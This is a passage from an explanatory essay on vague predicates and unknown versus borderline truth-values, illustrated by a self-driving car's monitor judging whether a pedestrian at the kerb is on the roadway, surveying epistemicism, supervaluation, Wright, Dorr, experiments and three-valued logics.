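All these accounts replace one sharp line with two. With the three candidate lines above, a person whose centre is 31 centimetres back from the kerb is clearly off the roadway and one at 29 centimetres is borderline, but nothing in English puts a boundary at 30. The third-status account needs an exact point at which "clearly true" becomes "borderline", and Shapiro's needs one at which speakers stop being free to choose. The boundary between clear and borderline cases is itself vague, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness,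 and adding further categories between "clear" and "borderline" only produces more lines.

When it is unclear which lines are admissible, Fine (1975) considers the various admissible sets of lines, then sets of those sets, as far as necessary. Tye does not claim that every case is clearly in, clearly out or borderline. He holds that there is no fact of the matter about whether any cases fall outside these three groups.

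Shapiro replies, and Ciucci and colleagues agree, that the exact edges are artefacts of the model. The model is meant to show that there are borderline cases, not that English words have exact edges. Similarly, a many-sided polygon can be a good model of a circle even though circles have no corners.

This defence is fair for a theory of language, but it works less well for a perception monitor, because a program has to output something at 29 centimetres and something at 31, and the car may act on the difference. A programmer can't use Tye's solution at all. The edge is still an artefact, so it makes sense for somebody to choose it deliberately and write it down.

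### Six ways to end up with a middle group

Vague language is only one reason a yes-or-no distinction can turn into three groups. Dubois, Esteva and colleagues describe six in *An information-based discussion of borderline cases in categorization*. The kerb examples below illustrate their scenarios.

| Scenario | Example at the kerb | Lack of knowledge or feature of the concept? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual property | "On the roadway" applies more fully the more of the body is over the road | Feature of the concept |
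| Uncertain boundary | The phrase has an exact boundary, but the labeller does not know where | Lack of knowledge about the concept |
| Closeness to a known boundary | The kerb line decides every case, and engineers single out people within 10 cm of it | Feature that a measure of distance adds to the concept |
| Several people | Three labellers each use a different exact line | Disagreement about the concept |
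| Ill-known object | The line is exact, but fog leaves a person's position uncertain by 20 cm | Lack of knowledge about the scene |
| Ill-described object | The detector gives only the one-metre square a person is in, and the kerb runs through that square | Lack of knowledge, from too coarse a description |

Dubois and colleagues suggest recognising a gradual property by putting "very" in front of it, which makes sense for "young" but not for "single". They offer this only as a sufficient test, so a property that fails it may still be gradual. For example, "very on the roadway" is bad English, but "well onto the roadway" is fine.

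In the closeness scenario, nothing is in doubt. Their example is an exam marked from 0 to 20 with a pass mark of 10. A pupil with 10 has passed and one with 9 has failed, but both are close to the pass mark, and a teacher may want to treat them differently from pupils with 19 or 2. Under the centre rule, the woman in case B would likewise be definitely off the roadway, but only just.

Dubois and colleagues trace the scenario with several people to a lack of information, because the group as a whole has no agreed boundary. That description is strained if each labeller knows his or her own line and can see the woman perfectly well, since they then lack agreement rather than information. A natural measure for this scenario is the proportion of people who apply the word. With the three lines above, one labeller in three would put the woman on the roadway, and two in three would put the man there.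 With many people, the proportion becomes a smooth curve. A figure in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* shows one for "tall", assuming that people's thresholds vary around 180 centimetres with a standard deviation of 5. A man of 185 centimetres then counts as tall on about 84% of thresholds.

Dubois and colleagues warn against confusing degrees of truth with degrees of uncertainty. The woman's footprint is 25/60 over the road, so a gradual reading of "on the roadway" might give her a degree of 0.42. A tracker that has lost a pedestrian in fog might also output 0.42 as the probability that he is past the kerb line. When the fog lifts, the tracker's probability will go to 0 or 1, but the woman's degree will stay at 0.42 until she moves.

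The scenarios can occur together, as in case C, where rain hides the position of a figure who may turn out to be astride the kerb. People also disagree about which scenario case B belongs to. Dubois and colleagues discuss supervaluation under the uncertain boundary, as a method for someone who assumes that every case is in or out but cannot locate the edge. Fine, however, explained vagueness as a deficiency of meaning, which leaves no edge to locate. Epistemicists hold that a vague word has a sharp boundary whose place we cannot know, so they would put the woman under the uncertain boundary, though they can agree with Fine about every measurement the car has made.

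## Is a borderline case only a fact that we cannot know?

Epistemicists hold that "on the roadway" has a sharp boundary that nobody can find, so that the woman at the kerb either is on the roadway or is not. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of this view, set it out in the paper *Vagueness and Ignorance* (1992) and the book *Vagueness* (1994). He argues that if someone takes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, removing one particular grain ends the heap, and no amount of study will ever identify that grain. Roy Sorensen defends a related view in *Vagueness and Contradiction* (2001). On his account, a borderline statement can be true without anything in the world making it true, so an investigator has nothing to look for.

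Most philosophers find it hard to believe that a borderline case has a hidden line, but this view keeps ordinary two-valued logic, which is a large advantage. "She is on the roadway or she is not" comes out true, and a single line respects the penumbral connections that cause trouble for the Kleene tables. Williamson counts the simplicity and past success of classical logic in his favour. Pelletier and Stainton (2003), in *On 'the Denial of Bivalence is Absurd'*, answer that comparing theories in this way does not settle the matter quickly, since a hidden line brings complications of its own. Williamson has another argument that, if it works, makes the comparison unnecessary.

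### The argument from truth

Let P be "the woman is on the roadway". For this argument, bivalence is the principle that for every statement, either it or its negation is true. Anyone who thinks case B is an exception has to assert line 1, and the other lines are meant to follow from it.

1. Neither "P" nor "not P" is true.
2. "P" is true if and only if P, and "not P" is true if and only if not P.
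3. So it is not the case that P or not P.
4. So not P, and also not not P.

Line 2 is Alfred Tarski's truth schema. It looks too obvious to dispute, since calling the sentence "the van is parked" true commits us only to the van's being parked. Line 3 uses the schema to replace each claim about a sentence in line 1 with an equivalent claim about the van. Line 4 applies one of De Morgan's laws, by which denying an "or" means denying both halves. Line 4 is a contradiction, so on Williamson's view something must be wrong with line 1. According to Wright (1995), *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, an epistemicist would like to conclude that if a borderline case had to be a case where neither sentence is true, the notion of a borderline case would be incoherent and no concept would be genuinely vague.

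Pelletier and Stainton find two ways to reject the argument, one of which depends on the meaning of "not". Suppose "not P" is true whenever P is anything other than true. Then a borderline P has a true negation, and a person who believes in three truth-values never has to assert line 1. Engineers may recognise this "not" because it treats a vague word the way the closed-world assumption treats a hidden patch of road. Whatever isn't clearly on the roadway counts as off it. This is a consistent way to talk, but it doesn't seem to be what a bystander means when she hesitates equally over "she's on the road" and "she isn't".

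The other place where a three-valued logician can resist Williamson's argument is line 2. If "not" has its Kleene meaning, the negation of a borderline statement is also borderline. A three-valued logician will accept that if "P" is true, then P, but has no reason to accept the converse, which Williamson's argument also needs. When P is borderline, it is false that "P" is true, so "if P, then 'P' is true" leads from a borderline statement to a false one.

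Supervaluationists make this reply more exact using the three candidate lines from the previous section. They usually hold that a statement is true if and only if it is true on every admissible line.

| Statement | Line 30 cm back | Line at the kerb | Line 30 cm out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | true | false | false | neither |
| "P" is true | false | false | false | false |
| "P" is true if and only if P | false | true | true | neither |
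| P or not P | true | true | true | true |

The second row is false throughout because "P" is false on two of the three lines. "'Not P' is true" is also false throughout, because "not P" is false on the other line. So line 1 of the argument holds on every precisification. The schema does not, because P and "'P' is true" differ in truth value when the line is 30 centimetres back. The supervaluationist therefore accepts line 1 but rejects line 2, and the contradiction does not follow.

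Williamson answers that the property in the second row isn't truth. A word that breaks the schema no longer does the job of the word "true", so the supervaluationist should call the property something else, such as "definitely true". This restores the schema, and with it the result that one of the two sentences about the woman is true. The supervaluationist then only has to explain what "definitely" adds, and Williamson thinks it can only add something about knowledge. "Of supervaluationism, nothing remains articulate", he concluded in 1994. *Supervaluationism without Gaps* (2013) defends the position he dismissed. This version of supervaluationism keeps the schema and gives up the claim that borderline statements lack truth-values, and the paper argues that it does not turn into an epistemic view.

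The argument seems good against people who want both a truth-value gap and the ordinary truth schema, since they have to give up one of them. But it does not show that there is a hidden line at the kerb, because proving that nobody may deny a principle proves the principle only for those who already accept classical logic. Wright emphasizes this point.

### Why nobody can find the line

Ignorance normally has a cause, such as a van in the way or rain on a lens. If the rules of English set an exact line across the kerb, epistemicists need to explain why no one has ever located it.

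Williamson starts from ordinary inexact observation. Suppose, unlike in case B, that the engineers have stipulated that a person is on the roadway when the centre of the body reaches the kerb line. A traffic warden judges by eye and cannot tell apart two positions within 10 centimetres of each other. She sees a man whose centre is 4 centimetres past the line and correctly says that he is on the roadway. But she doesn't know it, because he could easily have been 4 centimetres short of the line, where he would have looked the same to her and she would have said the same thing. On this view, knowledge requires a margin for error, meaning that the belief must be true in all situations similar enough to the actual one. The warden can therefore know that a person is on the roadway only if the person's centre is at least 10 centimetres past the line.

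A good tape measure shrinks that margin almost to nothing, so the principle in this form can't explain case B. It also has a logical problem. Given what "on the roadway" means, whether somebody standing exactly 5 centimetres short of the kerb is on the roadway couldn't have turned out differently, so there are no similar situations in which that same position counts the other way.

Williamson therefore applies the margin for error to differences in what the words mean, rather than to differences in where the woman is. What "on the roadway" means depends on how millions of people use it, and that use could easily have been slightly different. The line would then have been a little further in or out, but speakers, who can't see the line, would have judged the woman exactly as they do now. So if someone says "she's off the roadway" and is right, they are right by luck. Later writers call this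 sensitivity of meaning to tiny changes in use "semantic plasticity", and Domosławski (2022) builds a detailed model of ignorance on it.

To put numbers on the idea, suppose we measure how far the centre of a person's body is from the kerb line, in whole centimetres, with negative numbers on the pavement side. Suppose the actual boundary of "on the roadway" in English is at +3, so that everyone at +3 or further out is on the roadway. (The figure is invented, and if epistemicists are right, nobody could supply the real one.) Suppose also that small differences in how people use the phrase could easily have put the boundary anywhere from −7 to +13. Then someone can know that a person is on the roadway only if that description would have been correct wherever in this range the boundary had fallen.

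| Centre of body | Actual status | Status if the line were at −7 | Status if the line were at +13 | What a person with perfect measurements can know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | off | off | off | off the roadway |
| −5 (the woman) | off | on | off | neither |
| +2 | off | on | off | neither |
| +3 | on | on | off | neither |
| +10 (the man) | on | on | off | neither |
| +13 | on | on | on | on the roadway |

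At twenty positions, from −7 to +12, the question has a right answer that nobody can know. A sensor that cannot tell apart positions up to 2 centimetres from each other adds two positions at each end, for a total of twenty-four. A perfect sensor would bring the total back to twenty. No distance sensor can do better, because the car's engineers already know how far the woman is from the kerb. They don't know how far the line is from the kerb, and a sensor can't detect the line because nothing on the road marks it.

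The same reasoning applies to the woman's slow shuffle into the lane. A speaker could know that +2 is off the roadway and +3 is on it only if the line stayed at +3 through all those possible differences in use. Epistemicists think each centimetre seems harmless because nobody will ever catch the moment of change, and people wrongly conclude that there is no boundary. Williamson and Sorensen both accept that their view conflicts with the strong intuition that one centimetre can't matter. Watson (2026), in *Vagueness: Two Myths*, argues that epistemicism requires neither giving up that intuition nor accepting sharp borderlines.

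The margins also add up. A person with perfect measurements knows that somebody at +13 is on the roadway, but she needs a further margin to know that she knows it, because the limit of her knowledge would have been +23 if the line had been at +13. So she also cannot know exactly where her knowledge ends. This is why Williamson (1997) can say in *Précis of 'Vagueness'* that his explanation of ignorance predicts higher-order vagueness, which accounts that replace one sharp line with two have to treat as an extra problem.

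The margin argument explains why we would not know about a boundary at +3 if there were one, but it assumes there is one without giving a reason to think so.

### Who put the line at +3?

Almost everyone's first objection to epistemicism is that English speakers never agreed on a line at the kerb. Most have never considered the question, and those who have considered it disagree. Pelletier and Stainton object that epistemicists postulate facts about language that no speaker could know and that have no causal connection with anything anyone says or would say.

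Williamson agrees that meaning depends on use, so that two communities that used "on the roadway" in exactly the same way, in the same surroundings, would mean the same by it. But he denies that we should be able to work out the meaning from the use. No one has a method for doing this even where vagueness plays no part, and every method philosophers have proposed fails on simple cases. Our failure to see how the habits of millions of speakers determine a line at +3 would therefore be weak evidence that they determine no line. *What makes it a heap?* (Williamson 1996) traces much of the resistance to an unnoticed assumption that every truth can be worked out by someone who knows enough truths in precise scientific language. The engineers in case B are in that person's position, since they have every measurement and feel that the answer should follow.

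He also has a tie-breaker for cases where use is evenly balanced. A statement is false unless use does enough to make it true, so if speakers are evenly split over whether the man at +10 is on the roadway, he isn't. But suppose speakers are also evenly split over whether he is "clear of the roadway", a phrase that safety manuals use in its own right. Awkwardly, the tie-breaker makes that false too. An engineer who treated the two phrases as exact opposites would then get a different answer depending on which one she had written into the requirement.

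Pelletier and Stainton raise a further worry. If tiny changes in use constantly shift the line, a word may mean slightly different things in an argument's premises and its conclusion, and then we can never safely apply the classical logic that epistemicists set out to save. This seems overstated for someone in the middle of the lane, where a shift of a few centimetres changes nothing, but it's a fair point about people at the kerb, the only disputed cases.

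Some philosophers drop the assumption that a vague expression has one meaning. Braun and Sider, in *Vague, So Untrue*, revive an old view that Frege accepted, on which somebody has to remove the vagueness before words like "true" apply at all. Williamson's reply is an adequate defence because it shows that a sharp line isn't impossible. But the positive case still rests on the argument from truth, and a reader who can do without the truth schema has little reason to accept the line.

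### Ignorance without a hidden line

Crispin Wright's *On Being in a Quandary* (2001) rejects the choice between treating a borderline case as a fact that we can't know and treating it as no fact at all. Wright agrees with Williamson that being borderline is a matter of ignorance, and that it is contradictory to say that neither P nor not P. But he refuses to conclude that either P or not P must hold.

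Wright starts from how borderline cases feel. People looking at a reddish-orange patch are usually pulled both ways, or two of them tentatively disagree and neither can show that the other is wrong. They rarely recognise the patch as a member of some third category. If it had a status that ruled out both "red" and "not red", the two who disagree would both be wrong. Wright takes it as basic data that we don't know that they are.

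He calls the situation a quandary, meaning that we don't know whether the patch is red or how we might find out, we can give no reason to think there is a way to find out, and we can't say whether knowing is possible even in principle. Epistemicists claim to know more, namely that there is a right answer and that it is out of reach.

Wright's case against excluded middle, the law that P or not P, depends on the premise that we can tell colours by looking in good light. If a surface is red, someone can come to know that it is, and if it isn't red, someone can come to know that it isn't. Together with excluded middle, this implies that for every surface in plain view, either someone could know that it's red or someone could know that it's not. Nobody has any reason to believe this about a borderline patch. So if the premise is secure, nobody has a good enough reason to assert excluded middle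 for such patches either.

Denying excluded middle leads to a contradiction. Suppose that it is not the case that P or not P. If P held, then "P or not P" would hold, which contradicts the supposition, so not P. But then "P or not P" holds after all, which is again a contradiction. A classical logician concludes that excluded middle is true. Wright, like the intuitionists in mathematics, holds that refuting the denial of a statement does not yet give us a reason to assert the statement. Williamson's four-line argument therefore does not count against Wright's view, because it refutes only the denial of bivalence, which Wright never asserted.

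He and the epistemicists disagree about the premise about colour. Williamson would reject it for borderline shades, because he thinks a patch can be red without anyone being able to tell. The premise has some appeal when applied to the woman at the kerb, since it seems odd that a person could be on the roadway, in good light and with a tape measure to hand, without anyone ever being able to establish it. But it has more appeal for colours, because colour is a matter of how things look.

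Wright has to be careful about how much ignorance he admits to. Suppose we knew that nobody could know both that a person at +3 is on the roadway and that a person at +2 is off it, which sounds undeniable. If the person at +3 is on the roadway, then by the premise that such facts can be known, someone could know this. So no one could know that the person at +2 is off the roadway, and by the same premise, that person is not off it. It follows that if the person at +2 is off the roadway, so is the person at +3. Repeating this step centimetre by centimetre leads to the conclusion that somebody in the middle of the lane is off the roadway. To avoid this paradox, Wright must say that, for all we know, someone could settle a borderline case. If a monitor's log entry for case B meant "no answer to this could be right", it would go beyond what Wright thinks anyone knows.

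This view is demanding and has met criticism. Sven Rosenkranz attacked the step from quandary to the rejection of excluded middle. Wright (2003), in *Rosenkranz on Quandary, Vagueness and Intuitionism*, conceded that the main criticism "scores some hits" and then modified the argument. Greenough (2009), in *On what it is to be in a quandary*, raises further problems and prefers a simpler version, which drops the idea that a verdict on a borderline case may, for all one knows, be knowledge.

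### No ignorance at all

Cian Dorr thinks that both sides have misdescribed what happens when someone asks about a borderline case. *Vagueness Without Ignorance* (Dorr 2003) gives the example of a person who can see a glass just well enough to tell that it is between 60% and 70% full. If somebody who can't see the glass asks whether it is at least 65% full, the right reply is "I don't know". If they ask instead whether it is pretty full, "yes" and "no" are both bad replies, but so is "I don't know", because the questioner would conclude that the other person can't see the glass properly. Good replies would be "sort of" or "it's about two-thirds full".

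The same test applies to the woman at the kerb. If a colleague on the phone asks whether she is on the roadway, an onlooker who answers "I don't know" misleads him, because the colleague will assume that something, such as fog or a van, is blocking the onlooker's view.

Dorr explains the reluctance with a story about two people who look for fruit trees in a jungle and can signal only by hooting or yelping. A hoot tends to mean more fruit and a yelp less. At first the finder has to make one noise or the other, even for a tree in between, since silence would mean that she had found no tree. Later the listener becomes able to see when she has found a tree, but not how much fruit is on it. If the tree has 65 fruit, say, a hoot would suggest too many and a yelp too few, so she does better to keep quiet, and the listener learns to treat silence as a sign of a tree in the middle. She can count every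 fruit, so her silence doesn't come from ignorance of the tree. On Dorr's account, the middle region of a vague word comes from the same pressure on honest speakers, and a sentence is indeterminate when the conventions of the language don't favour it over its negation.

Dorr accepts excluded middle. He points out that people will agree that every star with a surface temperature between 3,000 and 5,000 kelvins is red or orange, and that Arcturus is such a star, yet are reluctant to say "Arcturus is red or orange". He thinks that this last sentence is true and that people avoid it because it invites the question "Which?", which has no straightforward answer. The awkwardness disappears when the speaker really is ignorant. A scientist who infers from an alien's eyes that its sun must be red or orange can comfortably say so, because "I don't know" is a good answer to "Which?".

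Dorr accepts excluded middle but gives up the assumption, shared by nearly everyone, that nobody can know the answer in a borderline case. Together, they imply that "this glass is either pretty full or it isn't, but no human being can know which". Dorr thinks this is what makes epistemicism incredible, and supervaluationists who accept both parts are committed to it too, even if they add that it is indeterminate whether the glass is pretty full. On his view, it is indeterminate whether the glass is pretty full, and also indeterminate whether the person looking at it knows that it is.

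Wright accepts that a borderline case involves ignorance but suspends excluded middle, while Dorr keeps excluded middle and refuses to call the case one of ignorance. The glass seems to support Dorr, because the two questions about it obviously differ and "ignorance" fits only one of them. An epistemicist can reply that "I don't know" misleads the questioner only because people usually say it when they can't see, which would be a fact about conversation. But he then has to explain why speakers show so little sign of wanting the knowledge they lack, since few people leave a conversation about the glass wondering whether it really was pretty full.

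In *Vagueness as Indecision*, John MacFarlane gives a different reason for the same lack of curiosity. He argues that vagueness is indecision about where to draw a line, and that calling something large partly expresses a plan for sorting. On this account, a person labelling images of the woman would lack a decision rather than a fact.

### Asking people

Several experiments have tested how people treat such cases. In *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates*, Bonini, Osherson, Viale and Williamson (1999) asked one group of Italian students for the smallest height at which it is true to say that a man is tall, and another group for the greatest height at which it is false to say so. If people had a shared, sharp idea of the boundary, the two averages should have nearly met. They were about 178 and 167 centimetres, leaving a gap in which neither group was willing to answer. Other vague words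 gave gaps as well.

A gap like this looks like evidence for a middle status, but Bonini and colleagues explain it by ignorance. If people think there's a boundary but aren't sure where, and would rather leave a word unused than misuse it, the first group will aim high and the second will aim low. Someone who suspected that the limit was around 172 might answer 178 to the first question and 167 to the second. This explanation is plausible, but we would also expect a gap if there were a middle status, or if people behaved like Dorr's cautious signallers.

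*The Psychology of Vagueness* (Alxatib and Pelletier, 2011) let people express their judgements more fully. Its 76 participants saw a drawing of five men in a police line-up, with heights from 5 feet 4 inches to 6 feet 6 inches, and marked statements about each man as true, false or "can't tell". These are the results for the man of middle height, who was 5 feet 11 inches (about 180 centimetres).

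| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

Only one person in eleven chose "can't tell" for the plain statement that the man is tall. If people experienced borderline cases as facts hidden from them, more of them should have chosen it. Dorr would expect the low figure, since "can't tell" suggests a bad view of the man. The even split on "tall" is what we would expect from Wright's and Shapiro's descriptions.

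The second row is odd on any two-valued account. Of the 76 people, 34 said that "he is tall" is false and 51 said that "he is not tall" is false, so at least nine rejected both. Many also accepted the contradiction "tall and not tall". Carelessness doesn't explain these answers, because only about 5% accepted the contradiction for the tallest man.

In *Contradictions at the Borders*, Ripley (2011) found a similar result for the word "near". He showed 149 students seven pairs of shapes, each a circle and a square, at distances ranging from far apart to touching. The students rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the circle both is and isn't near the square, or that it neither is nor isn't. Agreement was low at both ends of the series and highest for pairs in between, where the average was still only around the middle of the scale. Students agreed with the "both" and "neither" sentences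 about equally. They could all see exactly how far apart the shapes were, just as the car can detect exactly where the woman is.

On Williamson's view, "tall and not tall" is false wherever English draws the line, and it is false on Fine's view too. Both have to say that people who accept it are mistaken or speaking loosely, perhaps meaning that the man is tall in one way and not in another. That reply is not far-fetched, since "it is and it isn't" is ordinary English, but it shows how hard it is to refute a theory of truth with a questionnaire. The responses are direct evidence about psychological claims, such as the claim that people think of "tall" as having a boundary they can't locate, and the "can't tell" column counts against that claim. They bear only indirectly, through that psychological claim, on Williamson's view that the boundary exists. Speakers could believe in a sharp line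 where there is none, and epistemicists have always said that speakers are in no position to see the line that exists.

Experiments can't support the view that a borderline case falls on one side of a sharp line we cannot know, because if no pattern of answers could reveal the line, none could confirm that it exists.

### Looking again

If epistemicists are right, the word "unknown" applies to both the hidden patch behind the van and the woman at the kerb. In each case, a statement is true or false and the monitor can't tell which, though the two kinds of ignorance would still be different.

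In case A, a second camera in the right place would have given the car the answer. If the van drives off before anyone looks, the log will never be complete, but somebody standing in the right spot at the time would have known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an absolute borderline case is different because the question itself is incomplete. Epistemicists would reject this, since they think the question about the woman is complete and has an answer. They agree, however, that nobody could see that answer from any position.

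So the epistemicist thinks that one completion of the partial model is right in case B too, but the car could stop, reverse and measure the woman again without finding out which.

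## Can logic alone tell unknown from borderline?

Suppose a log records the same ½ for the hidden patch behind the van and for the woman at the kerb. An engineer could tell some meanings of ½ apart by how they behave in a calculation. *Three-valued logics for incomplete information and epistemic logic* (Ciucci and Dubois, 2012) lists six meanings that logicians have proposed: possible, half-true, undefined, unknown, inconsistent and irrelevant. An undefined part makes any statement that contains it undefined, while an irrelevant part is ignored, so the statement's other parts determine its value.

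| Meaning of ½ | "false and ½" | "true and ½" |
|---|---|---|
| undefined | ½ | ½ |
| irrelevant | false | true |
| unknown | false | ½ |
| borderline | false | ½ |

The row for "borderline" follows Lawry and González Rodríguez, who use the strong Kleene tables to combine borderline statements. It is the same as the row for "unknown", and the two values also give the same results under "or" and "not". If the engineer uses these tables for both, she cannot calculate which entry is the woman.

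### One assignment in three notations

Ciucci and colleagues compare three ways a monitor can record the status of each statement. It can assign each statement a value of 0, ½ or 1. It can keep two lists, one of true statements and one of false ones, with no statement on both. Or it can keep two ordinary true-or-false assignments, a lower one that counts doubtful statements as false and an upper one that counts them as true.

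| Statement | Value | Lists | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The headlights are on | 1 | on the "true" list | 1 | 1 |
| The car is braking | 0 | on the "false" list | 0 | 0 |
| A pedestrian is on the roadway | ½ | on neither list | 0 | 1 |

Each notation converts into the others without loss. The value is always the average of the lower and upper values. Ciucci and colleagues prove that this also holds for compound statements, as long as the lower value of "not p" is one minus the upper value of p.

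In case A, the statement about the pedestrian is on neither list because the monitor has no information about the patch. In case B, it is on neither list because the woman is not a clear case of either. None of the three notations shows why a statement is on neither list.

### The same set of valuations, read two ways

A valuation assigns true or false to every statement. The completions of a partial model form a set of valuations, and so do the precisifications of a vague word. For completions, a statement is certain if it is true in every valuation, and possible if it is true in at least one. Ciucci and colleagues point out that, given the same set, a statement is true by Fine's rule exactly when it is certain, and false by his rule exactly when it is not possible. This follows directly from the definitions, which use the same test on the same valuations.

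For the woman and the man at the kerb, the three admissible lines for "on the roadway" give three valuations. A different scene can give the same three. Suppose the engineers have stipulated that the kerb line determines who is on the roadway, and a man is leading a woman across the street in thick fog. The monitor has established that he is a step ahead of her, but not how far they have got.

| The woman is on the roadway | The man is on the roadway | In good light, with no stipulation | In fog, with the kerb line stipulated |
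|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | line 30 cm back | both have left the pavement |
| false | true | line at the kerb | only the man has left it |
| false | false | line 30 cm out | neither has left it |

In both scenes, "if the woman is on the roadway, so is the man" is true in every row, and "the woman is on the roadway" is true in only one. The monitor would calculate the same results from both.

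In fog, exactly one row describes the street, and somebody standing next to the couple could identify it. In good light, according to Fine, all the rows are on a par. Ciucci and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a lottery. Everyone in the set of ticket buyers has bought a ticket. The set of possible winners can be just as large, but only one of its members will win. Philosophers who put the rows on a par disagree about what that means. Supervaluationists hold that none of them is the right one, while plurivaluationists, such as Nicholas Smith, hold that all are equally good. Williamson would say that one row is correct in good light too, but that nobody can find out which.

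Marking one row as the actual one could record the difference between unknown and borderline, but the mark would never affect a verdict, because "true in every row" and "true in some row" depend on the whole set of rows. And a monitor that could place the mark correctly would no longer lack the information.

Intervals can mislead in the same way. The woman's footprint in case B runs from 35 centimetres on the pavement side of the kerb to 25 centimetres on the road side, and a tracker might give the same interval for the centre of a man's body in fog. She covers all of her interval, whereas his centre is at a single point somewhere in his. In *Making sense of fuzzy sets*, Dubois and Prade call sets that represent incomplete knowledge "epistemic" and contrast them with "ontic" sets. They warn that confusing the two can lead to misunderstandings of basic notions such as distance. For example,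 two men whose centres the tracker places in the same interval may be up to 60 centimetres apart, whereas two footprints with the same interval cover the same strip of ground.

### "Single or not single"

In the table of four men, George's marital status is unknown and Paul is borderline tall. The Kleene tables give ½ to both "George is single or not single" and "Paul is tall or not tall". This is wrong for George, as it was for the patch behind the van, because the sentence about him is certainly true. "George is single and not single" also gets ½, although it is certainly false.

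Tye accepts ½ for Paul, and Fine rejects it. So although "p or not p" shows that the Kleene tables are inexact for unknowns, it doesn't help an engineer classify an entry in her log. If her monitor outputs "true" for "p or not p", p may be unknown, or p may be borderline and the programmer followed Fine.

A logic can separate unknown from borderline by giving ignorance its own symbol. *If I don't know, should I infer?* (Revault d'Allonnes and Lesot, 2017) does this in a logic with several degrees of truth, where the middle degree means half-true and a separate value outside the scale means that nobody could assess the statement. The rules for "and" and "or" ignore this value, so "true and unknown" is true and "false or unknown" is false. Revault d'Allonnes and Lesot designed the value for rating pieces of information on several criteria, where it makes sense to leave out a criterion that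 nobody could assess. The same rule would be dangerous on the road, because "the lane is empty and the patch behind the van is empty" would be true whenever the lane was empty and the patch was hidden.

Under their rules, "p or not p" is unknown when p is unknown. They concede that this is debatable, but argue that many-valued logics don't require excluded middle. That defence is fair if p could turn out to be half-true, but it doesn't work for "George is married", which must be either true or false.

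### What "borderline" tells a listener

Crosscombe and Lawry (2016), in *Exploiting Vagueness for Multi-Agent Consensus*, distinguish unknown from borderline by what a listener learns. Suppose that anyone below some height is absolutely short, anyone above some greater height is absolutely not short, and the heights in between are borderline. Someone who hears that Ethel is borderline short learns that her height is in between, while someone who hears that it is unknown whether she is short learns nothing about her height.

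Suppose a colleague in a control room knows only that the centre of a woman's body is within two metres of the kerb line, on either side. In whole centimetres, that leaves 401 possible positions. With the three candidate lines for "on the roadway", the borderline positions run from 29 centimetres on the pavement side to 30 centimetres on the road side. A report of "borderline" therefore reduces the 401 positions to 60, while a report of "unknown" doesn't rule out any.

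"Unknown" can still inform a listener who knows how the monitor works. If the monitor gives that answer only when its estimate is within 20 centimetres of a stipulated line, the colleague can infer that the woman is near the line. But he infers this from the monitor's design, and a monitor with rain on its lens might give the same answer for a woman in any of the 401 positions.

Epistemicists can accept the distinction too. With the invented figures from the previous section, a report that nobody could know whether the woman is on the roadway would narrow her position to one of twenty centimetre marks. The learning test therefore separates borderline cases from ordinary ignorance, but it doesn't show whether Williamson or Fine is right.

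Crosscombe and Lawry add that their method applies to "Ethel is short" but not to "Ethel is strictly less than 1.4 metres tall", since the second statement has no borderline cases. So if the engineer's requirement uses an exact threshold, a ½ in the log can only mean unknown, but she learns this from the definition, not the log.

### A second report

If the monitor has labelled the patch behind the van "unknown" and the passer-by reports that nobody is there, the engineer can add his report to the log, because there is no earlier verdict for it to contradict. Ciucci and colleagues prove that merging two compatible sets of "true" and "false" lists amounts to keeping only the valuations that both sources allow. If one source lists a statement as "true" and the other lists it as "false", no valuation is left, and at least one source is wrong.

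Suppose one labeller describes the woman at the kerb as borderline and another describes her as clearly on the roadway. If "borderline" is a complete answer, as it is for Lawry and González Rodríguez, the two labellers disagree, because the first label leaves nothing for the second to fill in.

However, the mathematics lets people merge borderline statements as if there were a gap. In *A Bipolar Framework for Combining Beliefs about Vague Propositions*, Lawry and Dubois propose that agents with conflicting opinions can soften them to reach a shared view. In the version that Crosscombe and Lawry use, "true" and "false" combine to give "borderline", while "borderline" combined with "true" or "false" gives that definite value. Their example is two people who disagree about whether David Cameron is an effective prime minister and settle on "borderline effective".

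They simulated a population of 100 agents, giving each agent a random value of true, borderline or false for every statement. At each step two agents met, and they merged their beliefs if the proportion of statements on which one held "true" and the other "false" was below a threshold. When the threshold was 0.3 or more, hardly any borderline values were left after 50,000 steps. This is unsurprising because merging replaces "borderline" with the other agent's value whenever that value is definite, just as it would replace "unknown". The rule makes sense for speakers who are negotiating how to use a word, and it fits Shapiro's view that competent speakers may go either way. It makes less sense for two labellers who are each reporting a status they think the case already has.

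Combining "true" and "false" needs the same care. If two cameras disagree about whether there is a person behind the van, the merged value is ½. This value makes sense as "unknown" but not as "borderline", because one of the cameras is wrong. Ciucci and colleagues compare the operation to forgetting the value of the disputed statement.

### Ignorance as a state of an agent

Didier Dubois, who co-wrote several of these papers, argues in *On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values* and in lecture slides, Dubois (2011), *Uncertainty Theories, Degrees of Truth and Epistemic States*, that the confusion begins when logicians treat "unknown" as a truth-value. The truth-values that a statement can have are a matter of convention. Engineers may agree that "on the roadway" is either true or false, or they may allow a third status for people astride the kerb. But no such agreement can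 remove a lack of knowledge, such as not knowing what is behind a van.

On his account, an agent's information leaves open a set of truth-values for p. The set is {1} if the information settles that p is true, {0} if it settles that p is false, and {0, 1} if p is unknown. Treating "unknown" as a third value alongside 0 and 1 confuses a set with its members. Ciucci and Dubois suspect that everyday speech encourages the mistake, since "it is true" is often short for "I know that it is true".

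No truth table can represent ignorance exactly, for the reason Fine gave with his blob example. When p and an unrelated statement q are both unknown, "p or not p" is certain but "p or q" is unknown, even though each joins two unknown statements with "or".

Dubois makes a similar objection to Nuel Belnap's logic, which has one value for statements that sources have both asserted and denied and another for statements that no source has mentioned. Suppose one camera reports a person behind the van, a second reports that nobody is there, and neither reports whether the ground there is wet. The second camera's report rules out "there is a person and the ground is wet", and no source supports that statement, so Belnap's table makes it false. The same reasoning makes the other three combinations false (a person and dry ground, no person and wet ground, no person and dry ground), although one of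 the four must be true.

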